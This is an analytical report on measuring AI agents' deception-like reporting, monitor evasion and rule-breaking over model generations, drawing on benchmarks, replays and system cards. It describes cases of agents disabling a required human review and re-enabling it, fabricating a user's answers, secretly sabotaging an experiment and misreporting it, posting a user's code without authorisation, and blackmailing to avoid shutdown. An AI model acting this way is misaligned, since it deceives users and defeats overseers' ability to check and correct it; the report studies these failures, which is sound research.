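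Covert pursuit of a goal is the hardest to establish from one session. An agent that deletes a failing test and reports success might be trying to look successful, or it might have learned that deleting tests ends the task. To tell which, researchers would have to change the circumstances, for example by removing the reward for finishing or letting the agent think nobody is watching, and see whether it still deletes the test.

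In Tang and colleagues' taxonomy, false reports by the agent fall under "inaccurate self-reporting". Unknown causes make up 48% of the causes assigned to this category, compared with 27% of episodes overall. So although this category sounds the most like lying, the log often can't show why the agent said what it did. It is reasonable to call these failures "deception-like", because the user ends up with a false belief whether or not the agent meant to deceive, but the data can't support calling them "deceptive".

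### Three ways to define the problem

Transluce, METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience draw the line in different places, so their figures can't form a single trend.

Transluce counts a message as overselling if it would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or better tested than the evidence shows, and if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. It still counts if the agent didn't lie on purpose or later corrected the claim. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, even if the agent openly says that it did so. In one example, a project required a human review before anyone could add code to the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, added its code and switched the requirement back on.

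Intent matters more when Transluce decides whether a case is severe. A case qualifies if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code reaching real users. Honest mistakes don't count as severe, but fabrication does. One agent used a broken tool to ask its user 16 questions and got an empty reply each time. It then made up specific decisions by the user and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. Transluce counts this as severe because the empty replies contained nothing the agent could have misread.

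A second language model argued against every severe finding before Transluce accepted it. The table gives the final rates, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% (4,990) | 0.0% (3,671) |
| Overselling | 1.8% (4,788) | 0.1% (3,627) |

These rates are so low that a 1% false-positive rate would account for more than half of the severe cases in SWE-chat. But the judge flagged only about four of Transluce's own 3,627 sessions for severe overselling, so its false-positive rate on that kind of session must be around 0.1% or lower. The rate could still be higher in SWE-chat if the sessions there are longer or more confusing.

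The two groups of agents worked for different people on different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that Transluce's agents were more honest. One SWE-chat user accounts for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1%. Transluce suggests this user's detailed review rules may be the reason, since they gave the agent more opportunities for evasion.

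METR scores each incident twice, once for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and once for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers behaviour within the task's limits, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Separate scores are useful because an agent can break a serious rule openly or lie about breaking a trivial one. In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR includes only deliberate acts, so someone has to judge intent before an incident enters the catalogue.

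Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, use the narrowest definition of scheming, which requires both a misaligned goal and covertness. But their category of "scheming-related" incidents is the widest, because either one is enough for an incident to count among the 698. They told the scoring model to classify a case as an ordinary mistake whenever it was in doubt. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus at 0.77 on a version of Cohen's kappa, slightly above the two reviewers' agreement with each other (0.70). This shows that the model applied the scale much as the reviewers did, but it doesn't show that either could identify an AI system's goals from a screenshot.

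Their highest-scoring incident shows the gap between the definition and the category. An agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer turned it down. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. The post was manipulative and harmful, but it was public, so it's hard to see it as covert.

The same event can count in one scheme and not in another. Here is how two cases would probably fare.

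| | Agent skips an automatic check and says so | Agent invents the user's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Counts if the user complains | Counts if the user complains |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion, usually not severe | Severe overselling |
| METR | Some overreach, no deception | Counts only if deliberate |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | At most scheming-related | Depends on whether a mistake seems more likely |

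### Should intent count?

There is a good case for counting false impressions whatever their cause. A developer who releases broken code because an agent said the tests passed has the same problem whether the agent lied or never checked. A false impression is also easier to judge consistently, since two readers can compare a claim with a test result but may disagree about what a model knew. Finally, a count that depends on written reasoning can fall simply because models record fewer of their doubts, which would make them appear more honest.

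The argument against counting careless overclaims and knowing misstatements together is that different causes need different remedies. A rule that agents must run the tests before reporting would reduce careless overclaims, but it might do nothing about an agent that misreports results it has already seen. A combined count can also hide an important change. Suppose careless overclaims fall from 95 to 40 per 10,000 turns while knowing misstatements rise from 5 to 20. The total falls from 100 to 60, which would suggest improvement even though the more worrying behaviour became four times as common.

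Language models' failures may also not divide neatly into carelessness and lying. *Why do models task game* studied models that cheat on coding tasks and found it unclear how much of the cheating reflects an intention to deceive and how much comes from a habit that happens to deceive. Models that cheated more also tended to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Both behaviours could come from a general indifference to truth, which is neither an honest mistake nor a plan to mislead. The correlation could also come from something else the models share, such as their developers' priorities.

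It seems best to count every false impression an agent gives and to record separately any evidence that the agent knew it was false. For each episode, a labeller could note whether the agent had checked the claim, whether it had seen contrary evidence and whether it tried to hide that evidence. Transluce's rubric already collects much of this, but its "severe" label covers both flagrant behaviour and serious consequences. If developers gave agents more access to live systems, more overclaims would have serious consequences, and the severe rate could rise without any agent becoming less honest. Reporting the two separately would show which had changed.

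## Are agents improving unevenly? Evidence from fixed tasks

The share of rule-breaking failures in a log can rise even if agents behave exactly as before, but it could also rise because agents are getting better at doing work correctly faster than at obeying limits and reporting honestly. Tang and colleagues suggest that training favours working code. This is plausible, because a developer can run automatic tests on millions of programs and reward the ones that pass, whereas checking whether an agent followed an unusual instruction or described its own work fairly usually takes a person or another model.

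This uneven-improvement hypothesis makes a definite prediction. Suppose two generations of agents do the same tasks for the same users, and the same judge scores them. If v is the rate of rule-breaking or false reports and c is the rate of all other failures, then

c₁/c₀ < v₁/v₀ < 1.

Both rates fall, but rule-breaking falls by a smaller percentage. In the made-up example, constraint violations fell to 0.6 of their old rate and other failures to 0.31. Those figures would support the hypothesis if they came from fixed tasks.

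| With tasks, users and judges held fixed | Other failures | Rule-breaking | Share of rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve unevenly | fall | falls more slowly | rises |
| Agents break more rules than before | fall | rises | rises |
| Agents improve evenly | fall | falls by the same percentage | stays the same |
| Agents improve most at following rules | fall | falls faster | falls |

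A rising share of deceptive or rule-breaking failures could mean only that these failures are declining more slowly than others. It could also support the much stronger claim that agents break more rules than before. Many safety tests report only how often agents misbehave, which can show whether misbehaviour is declining but not whether it is declining more slowly than other failures.

### What fixed tasks remove and what they add

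In a fixed-task test, researchers give every model the same tasks and rules, use the same software and number of runs, and score the results the same way. Users can't steer harder jobs to better models, so the cohort and mix problems of real logs disappear. The number of steps can still differ, so a model that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule.

A replay uses real requests instead. Researchers take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a newer model write the next response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT.

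Models rarely mistake replays for tests, which is one of their advantages. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. A model that recognises a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, the model mentioned in its own reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

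Measured rule-breaking can show a false trend if newer agents recognise tests more often. Suppose two generations of an agent both break a rule in 2% of the runs they recognise as tests and 10% of all other runs. If the first generation recognises 10% of test runs and the second recognises 60%, the measured rate falls from 9.2% to 5.2%, though behaviour in ordinary use hasn't improved.

Fixed tasks also become less useful over time, because they leak into training data and the best models eventually solve nearly all of them, which leaves few failures to analyse. Choosing tasks because an older model failed them introduces another bias. For example, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) built *BARC-Bench*, a set of 110 harmless-looking workplace requests that can go wrong, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's unannounced resignation. They started from tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted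 unsafely in two out of three runs.

If tasks are chosen because an older model failed them, a later model would tend to look better on them even if it were equally unsafe. Suppose two models each have a 20% chance of acting unsafely on every run of every task, and researchers keep only the tasks on which the older model failed at least two of three runs. The older model's recorded failure rate on those tasks would be 69%, but the newer model's would be 20%. Rerunning the older model on the chosen tasks removes this error if its failures were bad luck, but not if the tasks target a weakness that only the older model has.

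### Reliability and safety in Princeton's tests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy climbed steadily over that period, while overall reliability improved only a little.

The overall reliability score does not measure rule-breaking, so it cannot show whether agents are improving more slowly in that respect. It averages consistency (whether repeated runs turn out the same), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness (whether it copes with rephrased requests and faulty tools). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious violations.

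The table converts the results from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 into failure rates. Their compliance score is the fraction of runs in which the airline agent respected four constraints: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around company policy. Average severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one.

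| Model | Release | Failed runs | Runs with a violation | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 79.5% | 64.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 39.7% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20.5% | 6.4% | 0.60 |

Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, failures halved but violations fell by 92%, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from a different company, so the comparison exaggerates the progress between generations. But Rabanser and colleagues also found much lower violation rates in recent leading models generally.

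Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, failures halved again and violations didn't fall. That fits the hypothesis, but the published percentages correspond to 78 runs per model, with violations in four GPT-5.2 runs and five GPT-5.5 runs. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's violation rate is about 3% to 14%. The rate could have halved or doubled between the two models without this test detecting it.

The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is usually an ordinary mistake. Some of the improvement in compliance may therefore come from agents making fewer ordinary mistakes. Comparing failures with violations of the identity and authorisation rules alone would be more informative, but the recent models have so few violations that this would take many more runs.

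Rabanser and colleagues suggest that safety and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) improved because developers deliberately worked on them, while consistency lagged because developers didn't target it. This supports the broader idea that agents improve most at whatever their training targets, but it gives no reason to assume that obeying limits is one of the neglected areas.

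### Harmful mistakes in office work

*WorkBench* is a better test of the arithmetic because it gives both rates for many models on the same tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 models on 690 office tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. They divided the outcomes into correct work, harmless failures and harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person.

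Their percentages imply the following counts for OpenAI's main models, in order of release.

| Model | Failed tasks (of 690) | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 474 | 267 | 207 | 56% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 267 | 154 | 113 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 214 | 104 | 110 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 183 | 134 | 49 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 108 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 276 | 125 | 151 | 45% |
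| GPT-5.2 | 204 | 130 | 74 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 148 | 116 | 32 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 77% |

From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.5, harmful failures fell by 90% and harmless ones by 96%, so the harmful share of failures rose from 56% to 77%, with no change in the tasks or the scoring. The hypothesis predicts this slower decline in harmful failures, but the results show it only for careless damage, not for rule-breaking.

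GPT-4.1 failed fewer tasks than GPT-4o but did harm on 30 more of them, an absolute rise of 29%. GPT-5.4 also did slightly more harm than GPT-4o, so there was no lasting decline until GPT-5.5, which cut harmful failures by three-quarters. Anyone comparing only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 would have concluded that agents were getting better at finishing tasks but no safer. Harmful failures may have persisted partly because newer models give up less often, which could turn some harmless failures into harmful ones.

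In Styles and Miller's own figures, the best model, Claude Fable 5, failed about 16 tasks and did harm in 13 of them. This contradicts their conclusion that "the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways". Harm itself has become rare, occurring in 1.9% of tasks. With so few failures, the share that are harmful is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 57% to 93%.

They also conclude that capability and safety go together on these tasks, which is true, but partly because of the scoring. A task with a harmful side effect can't count as correct, so a model that gets 98% of tasks correct can do harm in at most 2%. ShellBench avoids this problem by using separate grades.

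The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. Styles and Miller therefore treat the improvement over time as an upper limit. They also corrected errors in the benchmark, which raised GPT-4's completion rate from 49% to 57% with no change in the model. All counts in the table come from the corrected version.

### Replayed ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's replays come closest to measuring deception-like failures on fixed requests. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use with GPT-5.4's responses to the same kind of conversations, and with GPT-5.4's behaviour after release. A language model graded the final response in each conversation and could read the written reasoning behind it. The rates below are per 100,000 responses.

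| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, replayed requests | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished when it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating facts its reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |
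| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |

The best evidence for an absolute rise is misstated tool results, which roughly tripled both in the replay and in real use. The replay makes a change in users' requests an unlikely explanation, and the increase in real use shows that the simulation didn't create the rise. The samples are also large enough to rule out chance, with about 130 cases among 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations.

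The rate is still per response, though. If GPT-5.4 used tools in three times as many responses as GPT-5.2, the two models would have about the same rate per tool-using response.

False claims of completion, the category closest to inaccurate self-reporting by coding agents, barely changed. Their share of failures would still have risen if ordinary mistakes had become rarer, but Williams and colleagues don't report how common ordinary mistakes were.

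Needless confirmation requests and false claims about background work became less common in both the replay and real use. The replay also predicted that false facts would halve and disguised calculator use would almost vanish. In real use, false facts rose by a fifth and disguised calculator use tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Drawing conclusions about the model from the replay would therefore be unwise where it disagrees with real use.

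Rates in real use are also noisy. For many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods, so a change of a few percent means little. The study covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations without file attachments and excludes coding agents, so its results may not apply to long sessions with many tool calls.

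### What system cards add

AI companies publish a system card, a report on safety tests and risks, with most major models. OpenAI's cards include results on difficult prompts that had led earlier models to produce forbidden content. Producing such content is a different kind of rule-breaking, because the developer sets the rules, not the user. Williams and colleagues compared four generations of models. They recalculated GPT-5's results because the graders had changed since its original card.

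| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, difficult prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hateful content, per 100,000 real responses | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content, difficult prompts | 5.4% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Sexual content, per 100,000 real responses | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing, difficult prompts | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
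| Help with non-violent wrongdoing, per 100,000 real responses | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The failure categories show no common trend. In real use, help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every generation, while forbidden sexual content rose by 59% overall. Of the nine categories the study compares, six were more frequent under GPT-5.4 than under GPT-5 and three less frequent. Users' requests may also have changed, so the real-use figures alone don't show that the models became more willing to break these rules.

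The difficult prompts hold the requests fixed, but they are a poor guide to real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content halved on these prompts but more than tripled in ordinary conversations. In the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the difficult prompts showed the correct direction of change in 7, about what chance would produce, and replays did in 12. A rise or fall across a series of system cards is therefore weak evidence that the rate in deployment moved the same way.

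Tests for deception give a more favourable result. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* averaged the rate of covert actions over 24 test environments and found that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as the comparison model. This is evidence of a real decline in deception, at least in those settings. But GPT-5 showed awareness that it was in an alignment test in 14% of samples, and Apollo couldn't rule out that it behaves worse elsewhere. Within single environments, Apollo found no consistent link between this awareness and honest behaviour, so test recognition is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

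### One scenario, several generations

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) aimed to find failures, not to measure a trend. They searched simulated workplaces for serious misbehaviour, then ran the most revealing scenarios on a range of models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to describe its own inner states. The project lead overrules the objection, and the agent has enough access to interfere.

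Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly, for example by replacing a key file with zeros and reporting that the experiment had gone normally. The same scenario also tested successive versions of Claude Opus and GPT, which allows a small comparison between generations.

| Model | Runs with unauthorised interference (of 20) | Secret interference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
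| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |

Neither series shows a steady trend. The increase from 5 to 7 between the GPT models could easily be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap widely (11% to 47% and 18% to 57%). The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to explain by chance, but it applies to a single scenario that the researchers developed partly by testing Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because a low rate may only mean that the search missed the version of the scenario in which that model misbehaves.

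Finding no cases in 20 runs is also compatible with a real rate of up to about 15%, so we can't tell from the last column whether secret interference is declining.

The report does illustrate how fixed scenarios become less useful for detecting misbehaviour over time. Its predecessor became known for simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that behaviour. A researcher who kept only the old scenarios would see misbehaviour disappear, even though a search for new scenarios each year would keep finding it. Neither approach would measure how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

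### Going beyond an agent's authority

Agents can break rules in many kinds of task by doing something the user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, found that agents did this in 19.2% of runs. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

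Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four current models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Every task had both a safe route to completion and an unauthorised one that nothing blocked.

The 19.2% comes from four models that were all current in autumn 2026 and came from different companies, so the study can't show whether overstepping is rising, falling, or falling more slowly than other failures. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. That applies only to tasks like theirs, which they built around known cases of overstepping, with added pressures. The rate in everyday use could be far lower.

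The study is still relevant to one assumption behind the hypothesis, that competence and staying within limits can develop separately. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task and, by calculation, in about 20% of the others. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, completion rates did not correlate with overstepping. GLM 5.3, for instance, completed about 95% of tasks but had some of the highest rates of overstepping.

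More reasoning didn't help either. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This comparison holds both the model and the tasks fixed, so it is fairly good evidence that extra thinking alone doesn't make agents respect limits. Training a new generation changes much more than the amount of thinking, and a developer could train specifically against overstepping.

Whether agents ask the user may matter more. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, and the difference persisted after adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task. If training rewards agents for finishing without interrupting anyone, they might ask less and overstep more. This would probably raise the overall rate only modestly. If consultation fell from 32% of runs to 10% and the overstepping rate in each group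 stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 19.2% to 20.8%.

### A direct test

None of these studies compares successive coding agents on the same real requests while measuring both broken rules and faulty work. A company could make this comparison by replaying requests from two periods on both the old agent and the new one. For the made-up agent, the result might look like this, in constraint violations per 1,000 turns:

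| | Last year's requests | This year's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 45 | 36 |
| This year's agent | 34 | 27 |

From the logs alone, the company would see only that rule-breaking failures fell from 45 to 27, or 40%. The replay shows that the new agent breaks rules about 25% less often on the same requests. The rest of the fall comes from easier requests or fewer rules. The company would then make the same comparison for other failures, which fell from 105 to 33. If the change in requests also reduced those by 20%, the new agent would have 61% fewer of them on the same work. A 61% decline in other failures, compared with 25% in rule-breaking, would be clear evidence of uneven improvement.

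A replayed response has no user to object to it, so a judge would have to look for failures without relying on pushback. The resulting rates wouldn't be comparable with Tang and colleagues' figures, but both agents would be judged by the same standard. The judge should also count the actions the agent took and the turns in which a rule applied.

The hardest part is reproducing the tools. A coding agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, when a model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator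 had access to the original conversation, the project's files, examples of past tool results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
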